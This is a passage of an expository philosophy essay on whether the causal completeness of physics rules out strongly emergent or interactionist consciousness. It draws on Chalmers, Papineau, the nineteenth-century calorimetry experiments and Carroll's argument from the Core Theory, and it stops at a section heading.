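# Does the completeness of physics rule out strongly emergent consciousness?

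## Strong emergence and the completeness of physics

A creature is conscious if it feels like something to be that creature, for example when it tastes coffee or has a toothache. Almost everyone accepts that human consciousness depends on the brain, but philosophers disagree about the kind of dependence. Some hold that consciousness is strongly emergent, meaning that it arises when matter is organised in a certain way, but nobody could deduce it from the physics of that matter, however much physics they knew. Some of these philosophers add that consciousness also affects the brain and changes what the body does.

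The main empirical argument against strong emergence starts from the completeness of physics, which many philosophers call causal closure. This is the thesis that earlier physical events and physical laws fix whether each physical event occurs, or at least its chance of occurring. The movements of a hand or a tongue are physical events, so the thesis covers them. Philosophers have concluded from it both that nothing non-physical moves matter and that consciousness is itself physical. A person can accept the first conclusion and still believe that experience is something over and above the brain.

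### Weak and strong emergence

A property of a whole is weakly emergent when it is surprising but derivable in principle from the parts, their arrangement and the laws governing them. Temperature is a simple example, since a gas can be warm or cold although no single molecule in it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Naturalism* identify the temperature of a gas with the mean kinetic energy, or energy of motion, of its molecules. Anyone who knew the mass and speed of every molecule could therefore calculate the temperature without a further law of heat.

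In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. Suppose, for example, that calcium ions obey the ordinary electrical laws in salt water and in dead tissue, but drift slightly faster in a living brain wired in a certain way. A physicist who had tested ions everywhere else and knew the position of every particle in that brain would still predict the ions' motion wrongly. The physicist would be missing a configurational law, a basic law that applies only when matter is arranged in a certain complex way and that changes how the parts behave. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in such laws, but knows of no compelling evidence for one, with a possible exception in quantum measurement.

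Some physicists use "strong emergence" more broadly. Ellis (2020), in *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, counts the properties of semiconductors as strongly emergent because physicists can derive them only by adding higher-level concepts, such as the structure of the crystal. In the narrower sense that matters for consciousness, the arrangement of the atoms is already among the starting facts, so needing new concepts to describe a transistor does not indicate a new basic law.

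Strong emergence need not change how particles move, as the imaginary ion law does. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of a strongly emergent quality. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could not deduce what it is like to see red, and that a world physically identical to this one but without any experience seems logically coherent. If he is right, there must be further basic laws that connect brain states with experiences. Those laws could hold even if every particle moved exactly as ordinary physics predicts.

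New qualities and new physical behaviour could occur separately or together. According to epiphenomenalism, experience is a new quality that has no effect on matter. Alternatively, complex wholes might obey configurational laws without having any new qualities, so that familiar physical qualities behave in unfamiliar ways. Or experience might be both new and active, figuring in the laws governing how matter moves. This is a form of interactionism, the view that non-physical minds or mental properties change what happens in the physical world. Finding that ions in living brains obey the ordinary laws exactly would be evidence against new behaviour, but it would not directly show whether an additional quality accompanies the ions.

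### Fields, energy and chance

A field assigns a value to every point of space at every moment. A weather map of temperatures is a rough model of one. The electric field gives the strength and direction of the push that a charged particle would receive at each point. Modern physics describes electrons and other particles as disturbances in fields of their own, so anything that moved matter would have to change the behavior of some field.

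Physicists calculate energy from the motions and positions of things, and the total in an isolated system stays the same. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* gives the example of a cue ball that stops dead while the ball it struck rolls away with the energy. A ball thrown upwards slows down as its energy of motion turns into stored energy, which turns back into motion as the ball falls. Gibb (2015), in *Physical Determinability*, states the law for both energy and momentum (mass times velocity). Changes inside a conservative system can redistribute these quantities but cannot alter their totals, and every physical system is either conservative or part of a larger system that is. A soul that pushed ions about without giving up any energy would seem to break this law, though interactionists dispute that a mind must act by pushing.

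Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at small scales, introduces chance into physics. It assigns each possible outcome of a measurement a number called an amplitude, which is like an arrow with a length and a direction. When an outcome can come about in two ways, physicists add the arrows. If the arrows have equal length and point in opposite directions, they cancel, and the outcome never occurs. Ordinary probabilities cannot cancel like this. Physicists use the Born rule to get a probability from an amplitude by squaring the arrow's length. If the two possible outcomes of a measurement have amplitudes of length 0.6 and 0.8, their probabilities are 36% and 64%.

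Between measurements, the amplitudes change smoothly according to a deterministic equation, but a measurement always gives a single outcome. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, the state then collapses, meaning that it jumps from one with several possible outcomes to one with a single outcome. Other interpretations have no collapse. As Chalmers points out, nobody knows exactly what makes something a measurement. If collapse happens, and only in special high-level circumstances, then the rule for it is already something like a configurational law within standard physics.

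### How to state completeness

The simplest version of the completeness of physics would be that every physical effect has a physical cause. This is too weak to exclude anything an interactionist believes. Suppose a signal from Anna's motor cortex and a push from a non-physical soul together raise her hand, which would have stayed down without the soul. The movement still has a physical cause, the signal. The principle must therefore require a sufficient physical cause, one that is enough to produce the effect without non-physical help.

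A sufficient physical cause could still work through something non-physical. An event in Anna's brain might guarantee the movement, but only by first producing a decision in her soul, which then sets the nerves going. Papineau (2005), in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, rules this out by requiring "a sufficient immediate physical cause", one with no non-physical step between it and its effect.

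The simple wording is also too strong. The big bang was presumably a physical event, and Montero, in *Varieties of Causal Closure*, notes that it may have had no cause. Papineau accordingly limits the requirement to effects that have a sufficient immediate cause. This limit also exempts radioactive decay. One of two identical atoms may decay within the hour while the other does not, and according to standard quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determined which one would.

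But if the thesis merely exempted such events, much of the world might fall outside it. Papineau's older formula in *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), "All physical effects have complete physical causes", covers chance events. *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism* (Lowe 2000) quotes his explanation that complete causes by themselves "suffice by physical law to fix the chances" of their effects. Suppose the state of a nerve cell and the laws of physics give the cell a 30% chance of releasing a packet of transmitter in the next moment. A non-physical act of will that raised the chance to 40% would contradict completeness as plainly as a push would. Indeterminism alone therefore makes no room for a non-physical will, because the will would have to change chances that, on this thesis, physics has already fixed.

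In a footnote in *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau drops the word "cause" and says that prior physical events, under physical law, determine the chances of all physical events. Some theories of causation would not count everything that determines an event as a cause of it, but the argument against independent minds does not depend on whether those theories are right.

### What "physical" means

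The philosopher Carl Hempel identified a difficulty in defining "physical", now known as Hempel's dilemma. If the word covers only what is in current physics, completeness is probably false, because physicists have repeatedly had to add new basic entities and will probably do so again. If it covers whatever would be in an ideal, finished physics, nobody yet knows what the completeness thesis means. Montero adds a worse problem, which is that a finished physics might include minds. The physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that acts of consciousness bring about the collapse of the wave function. If so, a final physics could contain consciousness as a basic ingredient. Completeness and dualism, the view that the mental is distinct from the physical, would then both be true.

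The usual solution is to define the physical by what it is not. Montero proposes that "physical" should mean "fundamentally non-mental" in this debate. Papineau offers "neither essentially mental nor biological", along with two narrower definitions. One includes only things of the same general kind as those in current physics, meaning that they are found throughout space and time and can be described with simple mathematics. The other equates the physical with the microscopic. None of these definitions requires a final list of particles and forces.

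The choice determines whether the imaginary law about calcium ions counts as physical. Suppose the law mentions only cells and their wiring, not pain or thought. If "physical" means non-mental, the law is physical, and completeness could be true even though every textbook is wrong about ions in living brains. If a physical law has to be mathematically simple and apply everywhere, completeness is false in that world. Chalmers similarly observes that one could always absorb configurational laws into a new and highly complicated set of low-level laws, but the ordinary laws would still not fully describe what particles do. Physicists who say that the known laws already cover everything in a brain are therefore making a stronger claim than philosophers who say only that no basic cause of a bodily movement is mental.

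### The causal argument

With completeness in hand, the argument for physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is short:

1. Mental events have physical effects.
2. Physics is complete.
3. The physical effects of mental events are not routinely caused twice over, by two independent causes each of which would have been enough.

Therefore, mental events are physical.

Premise 1 implies, for example, that thirst causes the arm movement that brings a glass to the lips. Premise 2 implies that earlier physical events are enough to cause the movement, or to fix its chance of happening. If the thirst were separate from those events, the movement would have two full causes, and so would nearly everything else that people do on purpose. Premise 3 rules that out, so the thirst must be one of the physical causes, or part of one.

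Completeness and premise 3 together support the claim that nothing non-physical makes a difference to how matter moves. Premise 1 is needed to draw a conclusion about what the mind is, and that conclusion applies only to mental events that have physical effects.

| Position | Premise rejected | What its defenders hold instead |
|---|---|---|
| Physicalism | None | Mental events are physical, or physical events wholly constitute them |
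| Interactionism, including strong emergence that changes motion | 2, completeness | Something non-physical alters what happens in the brain |
| Epiphenomenalism | 1, mental effects on matter | Brains cause experiences, and experiences cause nothing physical |
| Leibniz's pre-established harmony | 1, mental effects on matter | God arranged mind and body to run in step without interacting |
| Dualism with double causation | 3, no routine double causes | Actions regularly have both a sufficient physical cause and a sufficient mental one |

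Double causation does occur. Papineau imagines a man struck by a bullet and a bolt of lightning at the same moment, either of which would have killed him. But that is a coincidence, and a dualist who rejects premise 3 needs double causation in every deliberate act. Some mechanism would have to ensure that a sufficient physical cause was present whenever a mental cause acted, and Papineau finds no plausible candidate. Many physicalists also say that an action has a mental cause and a physical cause that are not strictly identical. They avoid the problem because they hold that the physical facts make the mental facts what they are, so the two causes are not independent.

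Lowe doubts that any wording of premise 2 can make the argument work. Some wordings are too strong, such as "No physical effect has a non-physical cause." This yields the conclusion from premise 1 without premise 3, and an interactionist will reply that it merely asserts what is in dispute. Other wordings are too weak, such as "Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause at some earlier time." An emergentist can accept this and hold that a purely physical early universe eventually produced brains, which produced non-physical minds, which now move bodies. Each movement would still have a sufficient physical cause if one looks back far enough.

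Lowe also considers a stricter principle: a physical event's immediate causes, their immediate causes, and so on back, are all physical. Lowe argues that even this principle allows a mental event to bring about the fact that certain brain events cause a certain movement.

These loopholes narrow if completeness means that physical law fixes the chances of physical events. In the emergentist history, the route from brain to mind to body depends on laws about minds, so physical events and physical laws alone would not fix the movement. The stricter principle, as Lowe acknowledges, does not require any physical event to have a sufficient physical cause. If we restore that requirement, and the cause is sufficient by physical law, it is hard to see what a human decision would settle. An interactionist does better to reject completeness openly and ask what supports it. *In Defence of Interactionism*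 does this, accepting that interactionism and causal closure are incompatible and arguing that there is no credible evidence for closure.

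## The historical case: how vital and mental forces dropped out of science

Papineau answers that charge with a historical argument. In *The Rise of Physicalism* (2001), he tries to explain why physicalism became prominent only in the second half of the twentieth century, and his explanation is also an argument for completeness. Scientists once believed in vital forces, which act only in living things, and mental forces, which act only where there are minds. Papineau thinks they gave up both after long study of living bodies revealed no trace of either. Completeness would then be an induction from many particular cases, like the conclusion that copper conducts electricity.

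Scientists abandoned vital and mental forces only recently. Papineau (2009) remarks in *Physicalism and the Human Sciences* that a century earlier, most working scientists would happily have agreed that non-physical processes occur in living bodies and intelligent minds. Their physics gave them no reason to object, though for a short time in the seventeenth century some physicists had thought it did.

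### Descartes, Leibniz and Newton

Descartes held that the total "amount of motion" in the world, the sum of each body's mass times its speed, stays constant. This sum does not depend on direction, so a car that rounds a bend at a steady speed keeps the same amount of motion. A soul could therefore change the direction of particles in the brain without breaking Descartes's law, as long as it did not change their speeds.

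In *Philosophical Naturalism*, Papineau reads Descartes as relying on this gap, with the mind steering particles in the brain's pineal gland. Spurrett (1999) is more guarded in *The Completeness of Physics*. He notes that Descartes put off the question of what power human minds or angels might have to move bodies, and never explicitly allowed an exception to his laws of motion. Leibniz did attribute the steering view to Descartes, and added that Descartes would have arrived at Leibniz's own system if he had known the correct law.

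Leibniz replaced amount of motion with two other conserved quantities. One was momentum, which depends on direction, and the other was kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. Suppose a ball moving at 3 metres per second hits an identical resting ball head-on. If the final velocities are *v*₁ and *v*₂, conservation of momentum requires that *v*₁ + *v*₂ = 3, and conservation of kinetic energy requires that *v*₁² + *v*₂² = 9. Only two outcomes satisfy both equations. Either the first ball stops and the second moves off at 3 metres per second, or the first keeps moving at 3 and the second stays at rest. The latter is impossible because the first ball would have to pass through the second, so the initial velocities determine the final ones.

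Leibniz also shared the view of the "mechanical philosophers" that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it. On that view a soul cannot affect how matter moves, since even a slight sideways nudge to a particle would alter the total momentum. As *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* recounts, Leibniz concluded that minds do not act on matter at all. It did not occur to him to conclude instead that the mind is the brain, because he had no doubt that the two were distinct.

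Newton's physics undid this result. Newton allowed bodies to accelerate without being struck, under forces such as gravity, and his laws describe how a body responds to a force without specifying which forces exist. He had a precise law only for gravity, but he had shown that gravity is far too weak to hold a solid object together, so he expected there to be other forces, and his successors looked for them. Spurrett's list of their proposals includes forces for magnetism, cohesion, chemical bonding and fermentation, and the forces of "irritability" and "sensibility" with which the physiologist Albrecht von Haller explained how living tissue responds to its surroundings. A force belonging to the mind was also on the list. The early Newtonian system did not require such a force to follow a regular law, so it could arise spontaneously, as people suppose acts of will do.

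### Helmholtz and the conservation of energy

In the 1840s James Joule showed that a given amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat. Hermann von Helmholtz's 1847 essay, *On the Conservation of Force*, described such conversions in a single mathematical framework. A ball thrown upwards loses kinetic energy as it slows, so physicists also counted stored, or potential, energy. By the middle of the century they had concluded that every force keeps the sum of kinetic and potential energy constant.

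The conservation of energy ruled out forces that come and go at will. Suppose a mind pushed a particle forwards along a track, then stopped pushing while the particle rolled back. The particle would return to its starting point with more energy than it left with, and the mind could repeat this indefinitely. A force that conserves energy must remove on the return journey exactly as much energy as it added on the way out. It has to depend on how things are arranged, according to a fixed law.

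A mental force could meet that condition. If *V* is a particle's potential energy from ordinary forces and *M* is its potential energy in a mental force field, a dualist need only say that ½*mv*² + *V* + *M* stays constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), many late nineteenth-century scientists assumed something like this, and the phrase "nervous energy" is a relic of their belief that mental processes store energy and release it in action. Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, names the physiologists Justus von Liebig and Johannes Müller and the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain among those who accepted non-physical forces that conserve energy.

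The biography *Helmholtz, Hermann von* places Helmholtz in the "1847 school", a group of young physiologists around Müller who rejected the non-physical vital forces that Müller's generation had invoked. One of them, Emil du Bois-Reymond, wrote in 1842 that he and Ernst Brücke had sworn to establish that only physical and chemical forces act in an organism. This was five years before Helmholtz's essay, so the oath was more a research programme than a result. Patton's *Organic Memory and the Perils of Perigenesis* describes Helmholtz's later dispute with Ewald Hering, who still explained perception partly by vital forces located throughout the body.

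Papineau's history is brief, and the blog post *Papineau on the Rise of Physicalism* calls it occasionally speculative. A commenter there who had been researching vitalism, the belief in vital forces, thought Papineau had this part right. Nineteenth-century writers held that all types of energy, including vital force, are "correlated", or interchangeable. They decided only later that no separate vital energy existed.

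### Balancing the energy of living bodies

Physiologists could test for a separate vital energy by comparing the energy an animal takes from its food with the energy it gives off. Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace began this work in the eighteenth century. They put an animal in a chamber surrounded by ice, measured its heat by how much ice melted, and compared that heat with the carbon dioxide the animal breathed out. Lavoisier concluded that breathing is a form of combustion.

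Early attempts to explain animal heat through chemistry left large gaps. In 1823 César Despretz calculated how much heat an animal should produce by burning carbon and hydrogen to carbon dioxide and water. According to Graham Lusk's textbook *The Elements Of The Science Of Nutrition*, the calculated heat was only 74 to 90 per cent of the heat Despretz measured, so up to about a quarter seemed to have some other source. Despretz attributed the difference to food, friction and the motion of the blood. Lusk attributes it to faults in the method, which would mean that a vitalist who credited the missing heat to a vital force was explaining an experimental error.

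Max Rubner closed the gap with experiments on dogs. He first compared how far different foods can replace one another in the diet. If food serves as fuel, the amounts that replace each other should be the amounts that give the same heat when burned. *A text-book of physiological chemistry* reproduces figures in which 232 grams of starch replaced 100 grams of fat in the animal experiments, compared with 229 grams calculated from the heat values. For dried muscle meat, the experimental and calculated figures differed by 4.3 per cent.

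Rubner then built a calorimeter, a chamber that measures heat, large enough to hold a dog for twenty-four hours. *The Elements Of The Science Of Nutrition* describes how he connected it to a respiration apparatus, so that he could work out from the dog's gases and wastes which substances it had broken down and how much heat they should have yielded. He could then compare this figure with the heat measured independently by the calorimeter. His experiments between 1889 and 1894 covered 45 days, over which the two totals differed by about half of one per cent. Spurrett quotes Rubner's conclusion that no single result left any doubt that warm-blooded animals get all their heat from their nutrients. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science says Rubner had proved that the conservation of energy applied to living organisms, or at least to dogs.

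Wilbur Atwater extended the method to people. His first experiments with men, reported in an 1897 bulletin of the US Department of Agriculture, took place in Middletown, Connecticut, in the winter of 1895–96. They used an apparatus he had been developing with the physicist Edward Rosa since 1892. The subject lived in a closed chamber while the experimenters measured his food, wastes, breath and heat. To find out how much heat leaked through the walls, the builders ran an electric current that produced 7.3 watts of heat inside the chamber for four hours. They found that one division on their instrument corresponded to a leak of about a quarter of a kilocalorie an hour, compared with the roughly 90 kilocalories an hour that a resting man gives off. In later experiments by Atwater and Francis Benedict, energy in and energy out agreed on average to within a fraction of one per cent.

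These experiments could have missed a small contribution of energy from the mind. If a man uses 2,400 kilocalories a day and an error of half a per cent would go unnoticed, the mind could supply 12 kilocalories, or about 50,000 joules, without being detected. Lifting a four-kilogram arm by 30 centimetres takes about 12 joules, so the mind could have powered some four thousand such lifts a day. It would need far less energy if it only triggered nerve cells and left the lifting to the muscles. The experiments therefore exclude a mind that supplies much of the body's energy, but they are far from excluding one that only steers the body.

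Whole-body calorimetry could also hardly detect a force of the kind that Liebig or Mill could have accepted. If a mental field took energy from the brain and returned it a second later, the daily totals would still balance. Spurrett emphasises that Rubner's work showed not just that energy is conserved, but that energy of known types is conserved, with chemical energy as the only ultimate source. Spurrett is right about the source, but Rubner's results do not show whether the energy passed through some unknown form between food and heat. Vicente considers this possibility under the name "odd-energy". Firing neurons would transfer energy into this form, which would then move an arm. A physicist would see energy disappear from one place some time before it appeared in another. Vicente replies that nobody has found such delays, but a whole-body calorimeter could not have detected them, so the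 reply needs measurements inside the tissue.

### Chemistry without chemical forces

The case for vital forces depended increasingly on chemistry. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a product of animal bodies, in the laboratory. Louis Pasteur later held that fermentation requires living cells, but in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with a yeast extract that contained none. Fermentation needed only an enzyme that the cells make. At the end of the century, a defender of special forces could still accept these results and argue that such forces act in chemical bonding, since nobody could explain why atoms bond.

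Spurrett thinks chemistry then gave the emergentists their strongest case. In 1909 the chemist Walther Nernst thought it reasonably certain that bonding needed forces besides the electrical ones, somewhat like Newton's gravity. In *Mechanism & Its Alternatives*, Broad (1925) still treated it as an open question whether chemical behaviour is ultimately different from the behaviour of bodies that merely collide, and he thought people should consider this alongside the same question about life. If a configurational law applied to two atoms joined in a molecule, another might well apply to a living cell or a thinking brain.

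Two years later Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied the new quantum mechanics to a pair of hydrogen atoms. Their calculation included two nuclei, two electrons and the electrical attractions and repulsions among them. When the atoms are close together, either electron may be near either nucleus, and each of these two arrangements has an amplitude. If the amplitudes add up, the electrons are more likely to be between the nuclei, where both nuclei attract them. The pair then has less energy than two separate atoms, so the atoms stay together. If the amplitudes cancel in that region, the atoms repel each other. The first calculation gave roughly two-thirds of the measured strength of the bond. By 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had come within about one per cent of the measured value by describing the electrons' motion more accurately, without adding any other force.

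Spurrett dates the emergentists' defeat earlier, to Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, and says that Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher who has written a history of the movement, attributes it much more to quantum mechanics. McLaughlin's emphasis seems better, because Bohr's model did not work well beyond the simplest atoms, as Spurrett concedes, and Broad still raised the question twelve years later.

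Nernst was half right, because the physics of 1909 could not account for the chemical bond. Physicists had to change their basic laws to explain it, but the new laws applied to a lone electron as well as to electrons in a molecule. The gap had looked like a sign of something special about chemistry, and a better general physics filled it.

Biochemists then worked through much of the cell in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that detailed research, especially on nerve cells, found no sign of effects beyond those of basic forces that also act outside living bodies, and that by the 1950s only a minority still believed in special mental or vital forces. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau attributes most of this change to physiology and molecular biology, and little to physics itself.

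### Papineau's two inductions

Vicente separates two arguments in this history. Papineau's "argument from fundamental forces" starts from scientists' success in tracing many apparently special forces to a few basic ones. Friction, cohesion and chemical bonding all result from electrical forces, and electricity and magnetism are aspects of a single force. Three basic forces remain on the count Vicente uses: gravity, the strong nuclear force, and an electroweak force that combines electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force. On this argument, it would be odd if mental force were the exception.

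This argument is suggestive but weak. Most of its cases come from lifeless matter, and the person it is meant to persuade believes that minds are unlike lifeless matter. The list of basic forces has also grown. Physicists discovered the two nuclear forces in the twentieth century and did not reduce them to anything Newton's followers had known, so a dualist can reply that the list may grow again.

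The "argument from physiology" addresses that reply. If special forces acted in living bodies, people who studied those bodies in detail should have found them, and they did not. Vicente thinks this evidence gives the first argument its strength. He also points out that the evidence supports a narrower claim better than it supports completeness in general. Against a dualist about the mind, one can argue that bodily movements have sufficient causes in the nerves and muscles, without claiming anything about every physical event.

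However, establishing that narrower premise would take a great deal of physiological evidence. Nobody has yet traced a decision through a living brain and accounted for every event along the way. Montero and Papineau (2005), in *A defence of the via negativa argument for physicalism*, say that current physiology has "surely" not identified all the causes of bodily movements. They rely on the more modest claim that research has so far revealed no irreducibly mental cause.

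### A belief that came and went

Vicente's own objection is that belief in completeness has come and gone, whereas one might expect it to have grown as science advanced if it were simply a lesson of experience. The ancient Epicureans believed in a closed world of atoms, and Leibniz believed in a closed world of impacts. Newton's followers dropped the idea, and scientists took it up again after Helmholtz. Vicente notes that people believed in completeness when they also believed in conserved quantities, though the Epicureans are a less certain case. Perhaps, then, people have believed in completeness because of their conservation laws, and later cited the long list of physiological successes as support.

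He does not think this refutes the induction, since a belief can have one origin and later acquire a better foundation. This belief now has support that Leibniz lacked, including calorimeter experiments on dogs and a theory of the chemical bond. The Newtonian interruption is still a useful warning that a physical theory can be closed according to its own equations and yet miss real forces, as Leibniz's missed gravity acting across empty space. But the forces that physicists had to add and keep were general, and none of them depended on the presence of life or thought.

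A second difficulty is that people disagree about what the record contains. Vicente cites the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who says that molecules behave very differently inside a living whole, and others who compare the parts of a cell to players on a basketball team. The players do all the running and throwing, but nobody could understand their movements without knowing that they play for a team. Someone who thinks this way sees many cases in biology where wholes act on their parts.

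Vicente therefore suggests asking about forces and changes of energy instead of causes. A biologist and a physicist may agree that the cell as a whole made a molecule move, and still ask whether the forces on that molecule were ordinary ones. Vicente thinks emergentists have no favourable evidence on that question. Asking about forces also helps with an objection in *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism*, which draws on the view that fundamental physics contains no causation. If that view is right, physicists can hardly have been collecting examples of physical causes, but they have certainly been collecting examples of forces. Vicente ends by treating completeness as the default position, which an opponent needs evidence to overturn.

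### Failing to find a force

According to the argument from physiology, we can infer that there are no mental forces from the fact that nobody has found one. Montero and Papineau acknowledge that physiologists might have been looking in the wrong place, like a man who looks for his keys under the street light although he dropped them in a dark alley. They reply that no other method of investigation has found special mental causes either. Introspection may reveal that thoughts cause actions, but not whether those thoughts are something over and above brain activity.

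This answer is too quick, because a failed search is strong evidence against a force only if the search was likely to find it. If an experiment had a 90% chance of revealing a force that existed, a blank result should cut the odds that the force exists to a tenth of what they were. If the chance was only 10%, the odds should fall by just a tenth. Adding more of these weak searches helps little if they would all miss the force for the same reason, as with daytime visits to the cellar.

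Spurrett offers a better defence, arguing that the case is "not essentially inductive". He accepts that one could list the special forces that failed and predict that the next will fail too, but he rests his case on the overall state of science, in which he finds neither place nor need for non-physical forces. Buchner produced fermentation without living cells, so no vital force was needed to explain it. Heitler and London likewise derived a chemical bond from electrical forces, without a special chemical force. Such results give us a reason to doubt special forces even if a direct search could have missed them.

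The strength of this defence depends on how complete the explanations are. For digestion, fermentation and body heat, they are complete enough that a vital force would add nothing. They are much less complete for a person deciding to raise a hand, as Montero and Papineau's concession about physiology implies. Spurrett complains that people can always find a clever way to place non-physical causes in whatever science has yet to explain. This is a fair complaint about someone who moves those causes from fermentation to chemical bonding, and then to the brain, as science advances. It is weaker against someone who held from the start that only consciousness is special, because they never predicted a vital force in yeast.

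Papineau gives another argument, about the brain itself, in *Philosophical Naturalism*. If his opponents were right, he says, physicists would not need expensive particle accelerators to produce events that current theory cannot explain, because they could find plenty inside people's heads. He takes this to be absurd. An interactionist can accept this inference and reply that hardly anyone has looked, at least with the precision that physicists bring to an accelerator. Most of the biochemistry in the historical record came from extracts, isolated tissue and animals whose thoughts the experimenters were not studying. If mental forces act only in intact, conscious brains, and only slightly, those experiments would probably have missed them.

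## The field theory case: why everyday physics is said to be fully known

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that we can know which forces act in a brain without looking inside one. Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, concludes that there is good reason to think physicists already know the basic laws underlying everyday life completely, including those that govern nerve cells. If he is right, experiments on particles have already ruled out a mental force, even a weak one that the physiologists' searches could have missed.

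His argument has six steps:

1. The laws underlying everyday life, whatever they are, take the form of an effective field theory, a quantum field theory meant to be accurate only below a stated energy.
2. One such theory, the Core Theory, agrees with all the experimental data gathered so far under everyday conditions.
3. Within this framework there are two ways to modify the Core Theory: change how the known fields behave, or add new fields.
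4. A change in the known fields large enough to affect everyday life would grossly violate what physicists expect of effective field theories, and experiments also limit such changes.
5. Experiments show that any additional fields are too massive, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. Therefore, we have good reason to believe that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

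Carroll limits the claim. He does not think physicists are close to a theory of everything. He also does not think particle physics is finished, since nobody knows what makes up dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect in galaxies. He offers good reasons for his claim but says that a proof is impossible. He distinguishes knowing the laws from understanding what follows from them, and in his blog post *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life*, he compares this to the difference between knowing the rules of chess and being a grandmaster.

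The argument also assumes that the world is entirely physical, which interactionists deny. It therefore cannot refute interactionism by itself, though it can show how much well-tested physics an interactionist would have to revise. Carroll lists some possible ways to avoid the conclusion, including mental influence on quantum outcomes and forces that depend on how matter is arranged.

### Theories with a known range

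In *Introduction to Effective Field Theory*, Holstein describes an effective field theory as a fully consistent quantum field theory that is valid in a limited range of energies. He introduces the idea with the scattering of sunlight by air, which makes the sky blue. The wavelength of visible light is thousands of times the width of an atom, so the light cannot resolve the electrons inside. A physicist can therefore treat the atom as a featureless speck and needs only one number to describe it, which measures how easily an electric field distorts it. The corrections to this picture grow with the energy of the light. By measuring the first small correction, the physicist can estimate the energy at which the picture will fail, without knowing the atom's internal structure.

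Newton's formula for the gravitational force between two masses, *GMm*/*r*², has no comparable built-in limit that shows where it will stop working. It turned out to fail where gravity is strong, which is why Mercury's orbit does not quite fit it. But Carroll points out that it could just as well have failed where gravity is extremely weak, or for fast-moving bodies, or for antimatter. Physicists could find out only by testing each case.

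In a quantum field theory, the limit is an energy. Physicists treat a field as a sum of waves, with shorter waves having higher energies, and describe only the waves below a chosen cutoff, Λ. The waves above Λ affect those below it only by changing the strengths of their interactions and adding terms to their equation. If space consisted of tiny separate pieces, for example, the only effect chemists would notice would be the values of those strengths. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, says that physicists now understand the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles and all the forces except gravity, as the low-energy limit of a deeper theory that may not be a field theory.

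In *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?*, the physicist Steven Weinberg gives an argument for why the laws should have this form. He argues that any quantum theory will very likely look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys special relativity at those energies and widely separated experiments do not influence each other. Weinberg calls this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously, and he notes that his reasoning relies on treating interactions as small corrections.

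An interactionist has most to gain by questioning this first step. According to *Spacetime emergence* (2024), an effective theory includes everything relevant below its cutoff, provided the system is already a quantum field within some wider quantum field theory. If a mind is not a quantum field, the cutoff does not guarantee that the theory covers it. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is "virtually no direct evidence" either way on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Carroll's case is therefore indirect, based on how well the framework has worked wherever physicists have tested it and on the absence of a worked-out alternative.

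### The Core Theory

The name "Core Theory" comes from the physicist Frank Wilczek. In *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), he complains that physicists use "Standard Model" for several different collections of theories, and that "model" suggests something makeshift that will be replaced. He expects physicists to add to the theory but thinks its core will persist. Wilczek includes gravity in the theory. Carroll does too, but only where gravity is weak, which excludes black holes, the very early universe and perhaps neutron stars, but nothing on Earth.

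Carroll writes the theory as a single equation. Without the indices that label directions and types of particle, it is:

amplitude = ∫ [Dg] [DA] [Dψ] [DΦ] exp{ i ∫ d⁴x √(−g) [ R/(16πG) − ¼F² + iψ̄γDψ + (DΦ)² − V(Φ) + (ψ̄YΦψ + h.c.) + ΣO(Λ) ] }

The left side of the equation is the amplitude for the fields to change from one arrangement to another, for example from one with an ion outside a nerve cell to one with the ion inside. To calculate it, a physicist adds up an arrow for every way the fields could get from the first arrangement to the second. The expression in the large square brackets, totalled over space and time, gives the direction of each arrow.

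| Part of the equation | What it does |
|---|---|
| [Dg] [DA] [Dψ] [DΦ] | Adds up all possible histories of gravity (g), the other force fields (A), the matter fields (ψ) and the Higgs field (Φ), using only waves below the cutoff Λ |
| d⁴x √(−g) | Totals the contributions from every place and moment, allowing for the curvature of spacetime |
| R/(16πG) | Gravity: R measures curvature, and G is Newton's constant |
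| −¼F² | The electromagnetic, weak and strong force fields |
| iψ̄γDψ | The motion of electrons, quarks and other matter particles, and their response to the forces |
| (DΦ)² − V(Φ) | The motion of the Higgs field and the energy stored in it |
| ψ̄YΦψ + h.c. | The interaction between matter and the Higgs field, which gives electrons and quarks their masses; "h.c." is a matching term that the mathematics requires |
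| ΣO(Λ) | An endless series of further terms, which allow for whatever happens above the cutoff |

Much of this has no direct bearing on a brain. The heavy particles decay almost at once, and quarks stay inside protons and neutrons. Carroll says that everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, he goes further and says that electrons, nuclei and the electromagnetic field are enough for all of human biology, if one ignores gravity and radioactivity.

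No term in the equation refers to cells, wiring or experience. Given the complete quantum state of a brain, the equation and the Born rule determine the chances of everything the brain might do next. Someone who thinks a mind changes those chances must add a term, alter one, or deny that this kind of equation describes brains. Carroll asks anyone who holds this view to specify exactly which change they mean.

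### Comparing energies

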